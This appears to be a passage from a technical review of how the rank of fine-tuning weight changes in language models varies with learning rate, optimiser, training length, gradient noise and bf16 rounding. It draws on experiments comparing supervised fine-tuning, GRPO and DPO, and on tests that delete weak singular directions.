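In SFT, the trend depended on the learning rate. The effective rank began to rise after about 25 steps at $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and $5 \times 10^{-4}$, but fell at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and $5 \times 10^{-3}$. In a separate comparison of optimisers, with at most 1,000 steps per run, SFT with the standard optimiser also worked best at the two rates where the rank rose. Llama-3.2-3B reached 43% on GSM8K at each of them, compared with 32% at the lowest rate and less than 1% at the highest.

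The RL method was GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to the same problem and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the group's average. With GRPO, the effective rank fell at all four learning rates. The higher two rates are weak evidence about normal training, because in the optimiser comparison GRPO with the standard optimiser left every tested model with less than 3% on GSM8K at $5 \times 10^{-4}$ and above. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$, one of the lower two, GRPO brought Llama-3.2-3B to 42%, about the same as SFT at that rate, but the adapter's energy became more concentrated in GRPO while it spread out in SFT. A better score on the task therefore doesn't require a rising rank.

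To find what caused the difference, Liu and colleagues tested two settings between SFT and GRPO. In one, the model trained only on its own correct answers, and the rank behaved as in SFT. In the other, they kept the same stored answers but subtracted the group's average reward, so that wrong answers counted against the model. The rank then fell as it did in GRPO. The prompts, batch size and optimiser settings were the same throughout, so the contrast is hard to attribute to the amount of data or the number of steps.

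An adapter can change which directions it uses even as its rank falls. At small learning rates, the adapter's output directions turned away from their positions at step 5 faster in GRPO than in SFT. An RL run may use many directions over its course while its weight change has a low rank at every checkpoint.

It is uncertain how far these results carry over to full fine-tuning, where thousands of directions are available. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) compared training stages of models that reason about images and found that the RL changes were concentrated in fewer directions in the middle and later layers. However, it compared finished models, so it does not show how rank changes over training steps.

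One adapter experiment, in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), varied the size of the data set by training adapters for RoBERTa-base on different fractions of MultiNLI. It counted "intruder dimensions", strong directions in the fine-tuned matrix that resemble none in the pretrained one. With rank-8 adapters, more data produced more intruder dimensions, but with rank-1 adapters the number settled at a similar level whatever the size of the data set. The count depends on a similarity cutoff and does not measure the rank of ΔW, so at most it suggests that an adapter with spare rank uses more of it when trained on more data.

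### One edit and ten edits

*Behemoth* comes closest to varying how much a model has to learn. Its model, which has 31 million parameters and a maximum rank of 256, first learned artificial facts about 120,000 subjects. Full fine-tuning then changed one fact, changed ten facts, or made the model give the same answer for every subject on one type of question.

The training set for a single edit contained 250 copies of the new fact along with unchanged facts, about 875 sentences in total. The 95% energy rank stayed under 40, compared with about 156 for a random square matrix of the same size, so the change was concentrated in relatively few directions. With ten edits the rank was much higher, especially in the MLP matrices. *Behemoth* gives these higher values only in a plot, so the growth in rank can't be compared exactly with the tenfold increase in edits.

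The ten-edit set was made by joining and shuffling ten single-edit sets, for a total of about 8,750 sentences. Each full fine-tune made one pass over its set, so the numbers of distinct facts, tokens and steps all grew tenfold. The learning rate may have differed too, because the best one was selected for each task. The rise in rank therefore can't be attributed to the new facts alone.

Another part of the experiment suggests that most of the added rank was unnecessary. When fine-tuning could change only some of the model's six blocks, the rank of the larger edits fell, in some cases by a factor of ten. Changing two blocks was still enough to make all ten edits. The adapter results also suggest that the extra rank wasn't needed. An adapter of rank 32 could make ten identical edits, although full fine-tuning used far more directions for them than for a single edit. Ten different edits needed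 rank 64. *Behemoth* bases its warning, mentioned earlier, against choosing an adapter's rank by this measure on these results.

### Which quantity goes with rank?

The strongest evidence is that rank rises when total tokens and optimiser steps increase together. With more of both, stable rank rose in Altaf's code runs, entropy effective rank rose in the image model, and 90% energy rank rose in the original StarCoder run. In the image model, relative displacement and entropy effective rank changed together when the learning rate changed, but the results with shuffled words show that displacement does not determine stable rank. There is no separate evidence, under any measure, that the number of distinct examples affects rank. The VOC runs show that rank can rise without new examples, and the higher energy ranks in *Behemoth* came with ten times the tokens and steps.

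## Why would longer training spread a weight change over more directions?

The rank of a weight change could rise during training because the model learns new skills that need new directions, because random errors in the gradient accumulate, or because of the way the optimiser processes each step. If new skills are the cause, a small adapter would eventually have too few directions for them, but if the cause is accumulated noise, an adapter that leaves it out may lose nothing useful.

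### How many directions one batch can supply

A linear layer multiplies an input vector $x_t$ by the weight matrix $W$ at every token position $t$. Write $g_t$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at that position. The gradient with respect to $W$ is then

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\, x_t^{\top}.$$

Each term is an outer product, a matrix of rank 1, so a sum over $T$ tokens has rank at most $T$. Plain gradient descent only ever adds multiples of such sums. If $N$ is the number of tokens processed so far and $d$ the smaller dimension of the matrix, then

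$$\operatorname{rank}(\Delta W) \le \min(N, d).$$

This holds for any data, but it stops being informative after very little of it. For $d = 4{,}096$, a single sequence of the StarCoder run has enough tokens to reach the limit. A thousand examples of 500 tokens supply half a million outer products in one pass. A small data set can therefore reach full algebraic rank as easily as a huge one, so algebraic rank is useless for comparing them.

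Under Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, even this bound fails. Adam keeps a running average $M$ of the gradient and another, $V$, of its squared entries. It updates the weights by

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, \hat M \oslash \big(\sqrt{\hat V} + \epsilon\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\oslash$ divides entry by entry, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, and the hats mark a correction for the averages' start at zero. At the first step $\hat M = G$ and $\hat V$ holds the squares of $G$'s entries, so Adam changes every weight by almost exactly $\eta$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.

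Taking signs does no harm when there is only one token, because the signs of an outer product form another outer product. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, prove that sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, reaches a rank-1 solution when it fits a linear layer to a single example. With two tokens the rank can jump:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 & -1.5 \\ 1.5 & 0.5 & -0.5 \\ 2.5 & 1.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

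The matrix on the left has rank 2, and the matrix of its signs, on the right, has rank 3. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with the same pattern, taking the signs raises the rank from 2 to 4,096.

That jump is smaller when measured by energy, since four directions still hold 90% of the energy of the large sign matrix. The effect on energy rank is stronger when many tokens contribute. If the entries of $G$ roughly follow a normal distribution, only $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the energy of its sign matrix lies along $G$ itself, and most of the rest is spread over other directions. A gradient confined to a few dozen directions can then produce a step whose 90% energy rank is in the hundreds. The same applies to LionW, the sign-based optimiser used in the StarCoder run.

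### Muon and weight decay

Muon is a newer optimiser that acts on the whole matrix instead of on separate entries. It takes the singular value decomposition of the averaged gradient, $M = U \Sigma V^{\top}$, and replaces it with approximately $U V^{\top}$, in which every direction has the same strength. Exact orthogonalisation adds no directions to those in $M$, so the token bound still holds, but it spreads the energy evenly across the directions $M$ has. If $M$ has full rank, a single exact step on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has a 90% energy rank of 3,687, far above the 2,090 of a random matrix. The total weight change can be much more concentrated if successive steps reinforce the same few directions.

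The clearest measurements come from pretraining. Qu and co-authors trained two models of 561 million parameters on about 11 billion tokens, one with Muon and one with Adam. The stable rank of the query, key and value matrices was notably higher with Muon throughout. These are ranks of the full weights, not of a fine-tuning change. For adapters, Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Kang and co-authors in which Muon made the singular values grow more uniformly and brought the effective rank close to the adapter's maximum.

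A more even update does not reliably improve the model. When Qu and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 100,000 mathematics examples, Muon scored 57.4% on GSM8K and Adam scored 61.7%. They attribute the gap to a mismatch between Muon and a model pretrained with Adam. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, also found that AdamW, a version of Adam with a separate weight-decay term, consistently beat Muon at fine-tuning models pretrained with AdamW. However, *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) reports that Muon-based adapters were generally stronger than those trained with AdamW in ReLoRA pretraining, which trains a series of adapters and merges each into the weights.

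Weight decay can affect rank without any learning at all. At each step AdamW shrinks all the weights by the same small fraction, $\eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. If $U_s$ is the optimiser's update at step $s$ and the learning rate is constant, the change after $n$ steps is

$$\Delta W = -\big[1 - (1-\eta\lambda)^n\big] W_0 \;-\; \eta \sum_{s=1}^{n} (1-\eta\lambda)^{n-s}\, U_s .$$

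The first term is a small negative multiple of the pretrained matrix, and it grows with every step. Pretrained matrices tend to have higher ranks than fine-tuning changes. In Altaf's measurements on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the stable rank was 17.8% of the maximum for the pretrained weights and 9.7% for the instruction-tuning change. Weight decay should therefore raise the rank of ΔW over a long training run.

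With a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, weight decay shrinks the pretrained weights by 0.5% over 10,000 steps. Altaf found total changes of 1–13% in seven released instruct models, so decay of this strength would usually account for a small part of the change. In an adapter, ordinary weight decay instead favours a few strong directions, because it penalises the squared entries of $A$ and $B$, and the smallest penalty for a given product $BA$ is proportional to the sum of the product's singular values. Both predictions follow from algebra, and no published fine-tuning experiment appears to have tested them by varying weight decay alone and tracking the rank.

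### New skills as new directions

Perhaps the most natural explanation for a rising rank is that a model learns one thing after another and each takes up a new direction. Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, prove that something like this happens in a simplified transformer. Their proof assumes that the attention matrices are diagonal, that the initial weights have a size $\alpha$ close to zero, and that training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero.

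Their argument depends on the fact that an attention head uses its query and key matrices only as a product. If both matrices are diagonal, the strength of direction $i$ is a product of two numbers, $u_i v_i$. With $g_i$ for the pull of the loss on that product, the two numbers change at the rates

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = v_i\, g_i, \qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt} = u_i\, g_i .$$

When both are tiny, both rates are tiny too, so an unused direction has to grow exponentially from almost nothing. In the first stage, the direction with the strongest pull reaches ordinary size after a time of about $\log(1/\alpha)/|g_i|$, while the others are still negligible. The loss stays on a plateau until then, drops quickly, and settles on a new plateau while the next direction grows. Each stage adds at most one to the rank. The proof also needs some technical conditions, such as that no two directions emerge at the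 same moment.

In their experiments, Boix-Adserà and his co-authors dropped the simplifying assumptions and trained image transformers on three data sets and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, using Adam and full matrices. The stable rank of the change in the query–key product rose gradually during training, as did that of the change in the corresponding product of the value and output matrices. The rank grew less on CIFAR-10, a small set of images in ten classes, than on ImageNet, which has over a million images in a thousand classes. This fits the idea that weights change in more directions when there is more to learn, although the two runs differed in much more than the variety of their data. We also can't tell from a rising stable rank whether the added directions hold skills or noise.

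All these models started from random weights, which is a serious difference from fine-tuning. In a pretrained model, $v_i$ already has an ordinary size, so $u_i$ can move immediately at the rate $v_i g_i$. Many directions can then grow at once, and the theorem gives no reason to expect them to grow one by one. LoRA does not meet the proof's conditions either, because only $B$ starts at zero. Boix-Adserà and colleagues leave the connection with LoRA as an open question. The best support from fine-tuning is that ten edits produced a higher-rank change than one in *Behemoth*, but the number of tokens grew along with the number of facts.

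### Gradient noise that accumulates

Each batch is a small sample of the data, so its gradient differs somewhat from the average over the whole set. These differences keep moving the weights even after the model has stopped improving. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, describes this process with a noisy quadratic model, which approximates the loss near a minimum as a bowl whose steepness along direction $k$ is $\lambda_k$. With batches of size $B$, the variance of the gradient noise along that direction is $\lambda_k / B$, so steeper directions receive more noise.

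Steep directions also pull the weights back more strongly, and under plain stochastic gradient descent the two effects cancel exactly. Once the process has settled, the covariance of the weights is

$$\Sigma = \frac{\eta}{2B}\, I ,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which means that the weights fluctuate equally in all directions. The change between two moments $w$ steps apart has the variance

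$$\frac{\eta}{B}\big(1 - e^{-\eta \lambda_k w}\big)$$

along direction $k$. For small $w$ this is approximately $\eta^2 \lambda_k w / B$, so the steepest directions dominate. Each of them levels off after roughly $1/(\eta\lambda_k)$ steps, while flatter directions keep growing until they catch up. The change therefore becomes more evenly spread with time, although the average loss stays the same.

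At the end of this process, every weight has independent noise of equal variance. The change to each weight matrix is then a random matrix, so every rank measure equals its noise baseline. It is less clear how the rank reaches that baseline, because each direction in the model is a direction in the space of all weights and can correspond to a matrix of low or high rank.

Shiromani tested the model with a measure called leverage, which is how much a weight change alters a language model's next-token predictions relative to a random change of the same size. A value near 1 means that the change has about as much effect as a random one. In the pretraining of Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the change over 814 steps had a leverage of 3.9 to 15 on ordinary prose, while changes over 30,000 steps or more had a leverage of 0.6 to 1.5. In Pythia-1.4B, another open model, leverage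 fell from 5.0 over 1,000 steps to 0.58 over 16,000.

The model fits this decline well, but other measurements depart from it:

- On mathematics and code, the leverage of the longer Olmo stretches was as high as 25, which Shiromani puts down to a steady drift that the model leaves out.
- The distance moved should grow as $w^{0.5}$. Over stretches of less than 10,000 steps it grew as $w^{0.35}$ to $w^{0.42}$.
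- The curvature and the learning rate are constant in the model but change over tens of thousands of real steps. For Pythia, stretches of the same length had 1.5 to 2 times the leverage when measured at their end instead of at their start.
- Adam's scaling makes the noise larger in flat directions, so the final fluctuations are not quite equal. Their rank would presumably be below that of a random matrix.

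During fine-tuning, leverage falls towards the random level but does not reach it. Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 10,000 steps. Leverage fell from 9.7 at the first measurement to 3.5 at the end in SFT, and from 118 to 31 in DPO. The SFT weight change kept growing, from 0.6% of the size of the starting weights at step 600 to 1.7% at the end. Either a growing share of noise or learning that has a weaker effect on the model's predictions would explain the fall in leverage. Shiromani did not report ranks, so the link from noise to the rank of a fine-tuning change remains an inference.

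The run on shuffled words had the lowest stable rank of all, which is hard to square with this explanation. The model could learn little from that text beyond word frequencies, so one might expect the weight change to be mostly noise and therefore high in rank. Altaf reports a final loss of 5.4 on Qwen, compared with 2.2 for ordinary Wikipedia articles. Altaf also checked whether the change mainly pushed the model towards frequent words, but the instruction and code runs did that too. A possible reason for the low rank is that gradient noise starts out concentrated in steep directions, and about 1,900 steps may not be enough for it to spread.

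### Fitting against noise

Real fine-tuning combines learning and noise, and the learning rate affects the balance between them. Liu and colleagues work this out for adapters. Suppose a step changes the adapter's matrix $B$ to $B + \eta D$. The matrix $B^{\top}B$, which records how the energy of $B$ is distributed, becomes

$$(B + \eta D)^{\top}(B + \eta D) = B^{\top}B + \eta\,(B^{\top}D + D^{\top}B) + \eta^2 D^{\top}D .$$

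The middle term is linear in the learning rate. It represents coherent fitting, in which steps build on what the adapter has already learned, and it mostly strengthens directions that respond strongly to the task. The last term is quadratic in the learning rate. Gradient noise contributes to it even when the noise averages to zero, because squares don't cancel, and the noise spreads energy more evenly across directions. Doubling the learning rate doubles the middle term and quadruples the last, so a higher learning rate tends to raise the rank.

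Liu and his co-authors formalize this as a theorem about a small artificial model whose prediction depends on squared projections of the input. An adapter trained by stochastic gradient descent learns a task slightly different from the one the model has already learned, and the input has many coordinates irrelevant to the task. After a short start-up period, for some pairs of stable learning rates, the expected effective rank, computed from energy shares, rises at every update with the higher rate and falls at every update with the lower one.

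The theorem also covers GRPO's subtraction of a group's average reward. In the artificial model, two related inputs stand for two answers to the same problem, and training removes their average error. This cancels much of what the answers have in common and keeps more of the difference between them. For example, with a correlation of 0.8 for the common part and −0.5 for the contrasting part, 18% of the common part's error energy remains, compared with 70% of the contrasting part's. Fitting can continue through the differences between answers, while the noise term weakens relatively more. The effective rank then falls at both learning rates.

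This matches the adapter experiments, where the effective rank rose in SFT only at middle learning rates and fell in GRPO at every rate. The theorem does not cover the fall in SFT at the highest rate, because it applies only to rates up to a stability limit. A larger gap is that the experiments used Adam while the proof uses plain stochastic gradient descent.

The theorem compares learning rates, but the same reasoning suggests that training duration also has an effect. As the model fits its training data, the part of the gradient that is consistent across batches shrinks, while differences between batches can persist. The balance would then shift towards noise even at a constant learning rate. Lowering the rate near the end of training, as most schedules do, works against this shift. Nobody has proved that duration has this effect in the full fine-tuning of a language model.

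### An invented timeline

The earlier example of a 4,096 by 4,096 weight change with 16 equally strong directions can illustrate how such a shift would affect the measured rank. In this illustration, the 16 directions hold the signal, the useful part of the change. While the model is learning, each step moves the weights the same way along these directions, so the signal's length grows in proportion to time and its energy in proportion to time squared. The signal's energy reaches 40 at time 4, when the model has learned all it can, and then stays there. Noise adds 1 unit of energy per unit of time throughout, because the energies of independent random steps add up.

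The 90% energy rank depends on how the noise is distributed, so the table gives it for two cases. In the first, the noise is spread evenly over the other directions, as before. In the second, which is more realistic, the noise has the singular values of a random matrix.

| Time | Signal energy | Noise energy | Signal's share | Energy rank, even noise | Energy rank, random-matrix noise | Stable rank |
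|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% | 3,280 | 1,600 | 32 |
| 1.6 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 80% | 2,060 | 760 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 4 | 91% | 16 | 16 | 18 |
| 10 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 2,060 | 760 | 20 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 50% | 3,280 | 1,600 | 32 |

The energy rank falls while the model is learning and rises after learning stops, growing a hundredfold or more between time 4 and time 40. The early fall resembles what Ryu and colleagues saw in RoBERTa-Large. Stable rank also falls and then rises, but it never exceeds 32 in the table.

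In real training, a model that keeps learning new things would keep adding signal directions, and the energy rank alone could not separate them from the noise. The noise might also grow more slowly. The distances measured in Olmo's pretraining correspond to energy growing roughly as time to the power 0.8. At that rate, the signal would still account for 68% of the energy at time 40, and the energy rank with random-matrix noise would be about 1,200 instead of 1,600.

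## How much of the measured rank is noise?

In the invented timeline, accumulated noise raised the energy rank of a weight change from 16 to over a thousand. Researchers have studied how much noise adds to real ranks by comparing the singular values of ΔW with those of random matrices, and by deleting or replacing parts of ΔW to see what the model loses. The energy rank of a typical fine-tune is fairly close to that of noise. But the deletions show that the weak directions affect the model, sometimes making it worse.

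### Comparison with a random matrix

The best-controlled comparison comes from Altaf, whose fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M also provided the evidence on longer code training. The instruction data were 10,000 examples from Alpaca-cleaned, a public set of prompts and answers, totaling about 1.8 million tokens per pass. All the runs on instructions and plain text used AdamW with a peak learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and no weight decay, so these ranks cannot have been raised by decay shrinking the pretrained weights. The loss covered only the answers in the instruction data but every token in the other texts.

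The noise baseline is the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. The table gives averages over the attention and MLP matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, with ranks as fractions of the maximum. The first column of numbers counts the directions whose singular value is at least 1% of the largest.

| Matrix | Directions above 1% | 90% energy rank | Stable rank | Energy in strongest direction |
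|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.973 | 0.541 | 0.097 | 4.2% |
| Wikipedia | 0.972 | 0.531 | 0.093 | 4.0% |
| Code | 0.975 | 0.543 | 0.094 | 3.8% |
| Shuffled words | 0.941 | 0.440 | 0.042 | 9.0% |
| DPO | 0.966 | 0.536 | 0.053 | 5.8% |
| DPO, half the labels swapped | 0.967 | 0.537 | 0.055 | 5.7% |
| Pretrained weights | 0.976 | 0.590 | 0.178 | 2.2% |
| Noise | 0.996 | 0.716 | 0.436 | 0.6% |

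The simple count makes the instruction-tuning change look almost like noise, as Altaf concluded at first. Energy rank puts it about a quarter below the baseline, and stable rank puts it 4.5 times below. Stable rank is so low because the strongest direction holds about seven times as much energy as it would in a random matrix. Energy rank stays higher because the other directions still hold 95.8% of the energy, and they weaken so slowly that it takes more than half of all directions to reach 90%. In a matrix with a maximum rank of 896, an energy rank of 0.541 means about 485 directions, compared with about 640 for noise.

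A matrix can have the same energy rank as a random matrix even when a few strong directions hold most of its energy. This happened in the earlier example with 16 strong directions, where the weak directions held only a fifth of the energy. Dividing 0.541 by 0.716 therefore does not show that three quarters of the energy rank is noise. A more cautious approach is to count only the directions that are too strong to be noise. Altaf did this for thirteen pairs of released models with up to eight billion parameters. Depending on the pair, the average matrix had between 22 and 243 directions stronger than any in a random matrix of the same shape and energy. The highest count was for Qwen3-8B, where most matrices have a maximum rank of 4,096. The true number of learned directions could be much larger, because a learned direction can also be weak.

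The difference between two unrelated sets of trained weights can also have a stable rank far below the noise baseline, so a low value doesn't by itself indicate fine-tuning. The main released version of the base model OLMo 2 1B is not the parent of the released SFT model, and their weights are unrelated. The difference between them still had a stable rank of 0.077, compared with 0.080 for the change from the true parent to the SFT model and 0.336 for noise. Trained weight matrices have strong directions of their own, which remain after subtraction.

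### Controls for what the data teach

The stable ranks given earlier do not distinguish instruction data from Wikipedia and code in either model, as they should if the spectrum of ΔW reflected what a model had learned. The most concentrated change came from shuffled text, which put 21% of the energy in a single direction on SmolLM2. Concentration alone therefore cannot establish whether a change reflects useful learning or noise.

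The DPO runs test this more directly. Altaf trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model on 10,000 pairs of answers, then trained a control with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of the pairs, which left no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the first model favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time, while the control did so 51% of the time, which is close to chance. Yet the two weight changes had the same size and almost the same rank by every measure.

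The two runs also shared many of their leading directions. They scored 0.27 on the overlap scale used above for code, compared with 0.28 for two ordinary DPO runs with different seeds and data samples, and about 0.04 for random directions. The strong directions of a DPO change are therefore reproducible, but they have little to do with the preferences. They may reflect the text of the answers, or the half of the labels that both runs shared. Whatever the successful model learned about preferences was too small or too spread out for these measures to detect, at least at this modest strength of training.

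### The same singular values in random directions

Every rank measure depends only on the singular values and ignores the singular vectors' directions. Altaf tested how much this matters on Qwen3-0.6B, whose post-training changed the weights by 12.7% of their original size. The base model solved 59.5% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, and the instruct model, which is the base model plus the real change, solved 64.5%. The base model solved only 4–5% when a random matrix of the same size was added instead, and 5.8% when the added matrix had the real change's singular values but random directions.

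This comparison slightly favours the instruct model, which received the problems in its own chat format. With the base model's prompt it scored 19.9%, mostly because its answers ran past the length limit. Of the answers it finished, 42% were right, compared with 7–8% for the randomly changed models. The directions of the weight change therefore have a large effect, even though no rank measure distinguishes the real change from its randomised copy.

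The result also makes it unlikely that the tail of this weight change is pure random noise. The strongest 12% or so of the directions hold 41% of the energy, leaving 59% in the tail. A random matrix with that much energy would have 77% of the norm of the one that ruined the model, and would probably do serious damage as well. Noise that builds up during training could be milder, because the gradient corrects fluctuations that harm performance on the training data, but this would not necessarily protect abilities that the training data do not test.

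### Deleting the weak directions

Deleting the tail of weakest directions from a weight change directly tests whether the model needs it. Altaf did this for Qwen3-0.6B at two cutoffs and tested the model on 300 GSM8K problems, with eight answers to each. Removing the weakest 1.1% of the energy, which took out about 17% of the directions, changed accuracy by +0.5 points (95% interval −1.3 to +2.3). Removing the weakest 59% of the energy lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, from 63.4% to 59.3%. Part of the loss came from answers that never reached a final result.

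The first deletion shows that a sixth of the directions contribute almost nothing to performance on GSM8K. The second removes most of the weight change, so it cannot show whether the weakest directions matter. GSM8K is also not very sensitive to post-training in this model, because the base model already solves nearly as many problems as the instruct model when each is given the prompt that works best for it. So a deletion could erase much of what the model learned in post-training without affecting the score.

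If the tail were mostly noise, shrinking it should help more than shrinking the whole change by the same amount. On all 1,319 GSM8K problems, halving the 59% tail raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error, while scaling down all directions equally to reach the same overall size raised it by 3.4 points. The benefit came from making the change smaller, and shrinking only the weak directions reduced that benefit.

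Noise removal worked better in a study of side effects. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, fully fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-4B on seven tasks each and tested them on nine other benchmarks. They treat a weight change as a few strong learned directions plus a random matrix. Since most directions should then be noise, they estimate the noise level from the median singular value. For a square matrix, they delete every direction weaker than

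$$\tau \approx 2.86 \times \operatorname{median}(\sigma_i),$$

a cutoff that minimises the expected error in recovering a low-rank matrix from random noise. In one MLP matrix of the Llama model, only 30 of 3,072 directions were above the cutoff.

The repaired models kept 97.3% of their accuracy on the fine-tuning task. On benchmarks where fine-tuning had lowered scores by at least three points, the repair recovered 81% of the loss on average. In the worst case, fine-tuning Qwen on medical questions had lowered its GSM8K score from 93.0% to 1.1%, and the repair recovered 88% of that loss. In these models, the weak directions contributed little to the fine-tuning task and considerably harmed performance on other tasks, as one would expect if they were noise that the training data did not constrain.

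However, moving the whole model part of the way back to its starting weights recovered 76% of the losses and kept 97.5% of task accuracy, so most of the recovery doesn't depend on deleting weak directions. The spectral cut was mainly better on benchmarks that fine-tuning had improved by accident, where it kept 73% of the gains, compared with 56% for the simpler method. Cutting the tail removed the other 27% of those gains, so some of the tail was useful.

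The deleted part also didn't have exactly the statistics of noise. Abro and Tahir report a 94% match between its singular values and random-matrix theory for the Llama example, which means that the two cumulative distributions differ by up to 6 percentage points. For a truly random matrix of that size, the difference would normally be well under 2 points. The method is also circular, because a cutoff at 2.86 times the median singular value classifies at least half of the directions as noise in any matrix.

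Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, found evidence of learned content among the weak directions. They fully fine-tuned three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text classification tasks where models can learn shortcuts. In one task, the model has to recognise toxic comments and can learn to treat the mention of certain social groups as a sign of toxicity. They measured shortcut use by the gap in accuracy between examples where the shortcut works and examples where it fails.

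Keeping only the strongest 5–20% of the directions reduced this gap by 23–68% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Keeping only the weakest directions made accuracy collapse faster than the gap shrank. This suggests that the strong directions serve the task, while the weak ones contain weaker regularities in the data, which the model learns even if nobody wants it to. But the gap may also shrink because deleting most of a change moves the model back towards its original state, before it learned the shortcut. Sun and Troitskii concede that they cannot separate the two explanations on most of their tasks.

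In the MLP matrices examined, 73–78% of the directions were needed to hold 90% of the weight changes' energy. Random matrices of the same shapes need about 79%, so energy rank could hardly distinguish the weight changes from noise. The spectra also looked the same when the model learned only to look for an artificial marker in the training data that gave away the answer.

### One direction in reinforcement learning

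RL provides the most extreme case of weight changes with a few strong directions and many weak ones. Cai and co-authors found that the strongest direction of each weight change accounts for nearly all of the reasoning gain. Building on this, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on arithmetic puzzles and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. Every ten steps, they discarded all but the strongest direction of each accumulated change, then continued training. The models earned lower rewards during training than with ordinary RL, but their test accuracy was almost as high.

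At the same time, the effective rank of ordinary RL changes remained substantial, and the tail held almost all the energy. The strongest direction can replace the full change only after Ye and colleagues amplify it to the same size:

$$\widehat{\Delta W} = \lVert \Delta W \rVert_F \, u_1 v_1^{\top}.$$

The amplification factor is $\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F / \sigma_1$, the square root of the stable rank, so it is about seven for a stable rank of 50. The paper notes that without amplification, the direction would be too weak to have an effect. The result shows that one amplified direction is enough to produce the reasoning gain, but in the model as trained, the other directions must supply part of it.

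Ye and her co-authors also tested what else the tail does by reducing the changes in five finished models to a single amplified direction and measuring instruction following, general knowledge and safety. The scores fell in 16 of 20 comparisons, often by three to five points. The main exception was a Llama model that had also gone through SFT, which improved on three of the four tests. Ye and her co-authors conclude that the tail preserves the model's other abilities. However, amplifying one direction several times over could cause the same losses, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of deleting the tail.

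They also argue that the tail must be systematic because its singular values decline almost linearly. This isn't convincing, because the singular values of a square random matrix also decline almost linearly over much of their range.

### The effect of a change compared with its size

Deletion tests depend on the choice of benchmark. Leverage, which Shiromani used to compare weight changes with random ones of the same size, avoids this by looking at all next-token predictions in a sample of text. For a small change Δ to all the weights, the shift in the predictions is approximately

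$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta^{\top} F \Delta .$$

KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and the Fisher matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the predictions are to changes in each combination of weights.

In the released models that Shiromani measured, SFT changes had a leverage of 5.4 to 5.7. Leverage was 388 to 1,508 for RL and 378 to 22,570 for DPO, but those stages had moved the weights far less. In separate SFT runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B, doubling the distance from the starting weights cut leverage by 50–62%. Leverage fell more slowly in DPO and stayed roughly level in short GRPO runs.

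Leverage limits how much noise can contribute to a model's behaviour. Suppose a share $f$ of the energy in Δ is random noise, spread evenly over the weights and unrelated to the rest. Noise has a leverage of 1, so the total is

$$\rho \approx (1-f)\,\rho_{\text{learned}} + f .$$

The noise then accounts for $f/\rho$ of the shift in predictions, which is at most 19% for the released SFT changes and 0.3% for the DPO changes. Noise could still make up most of the weight change. If the learned part had a leverage of 100 and only 5% of the energy, the total leverage would be about 6, close to the observed value for SFT. Noise can therefore determine the energy rank even when a small learned part causes most of the shift in predictions.

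The same reasoning applies later in training. If leverage falls as displacement to the power $-a$, the most recently added energy has about $1 - a/2$ times the current leverage. In Shiromani's 10,000-step SFT run, $a$ was 0.73 and the final leverage was 3.5, so the last part of the movement still had roughly twice the effect of a random change. That movement could include a large share of this kind of noise, but it was not purely noise.

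### Rounding errors that count as rank

Some of the rank measured in released models comes from rounding error rather than training. Most of these models store each weight in bf16, a format with only 8 significant bits, so a ΔW computed from two of them includes the rounding errors of both. Because the errors in neighbouring weights are practically unrelated, they form a matrix of nearly full rank, even if the true change has rank 1.

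Rounding can also hide a change completely. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculate that an update to a weight $w$ usually must exceed about $|w|/256$ to alter its bf16 value. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, and a typical RL learning rate is $3 \times 10^{-6}$. At that rate, a weight of 0.02 needs about 26 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes. In their RL runs, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% kept the same bf16 value.

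Training software usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small updates can add up. Without this copy, those updates are lost. Shiromani trained models directly in bf16 and found that 36–99% of the weights could never move, depending on the learning rate. At equal displacement, leverage was up to seven times lower than with 32-bit weights. Altaf had to discard a first round of fine-tunes because the same problem had left 77–98% of their weights unchanged.

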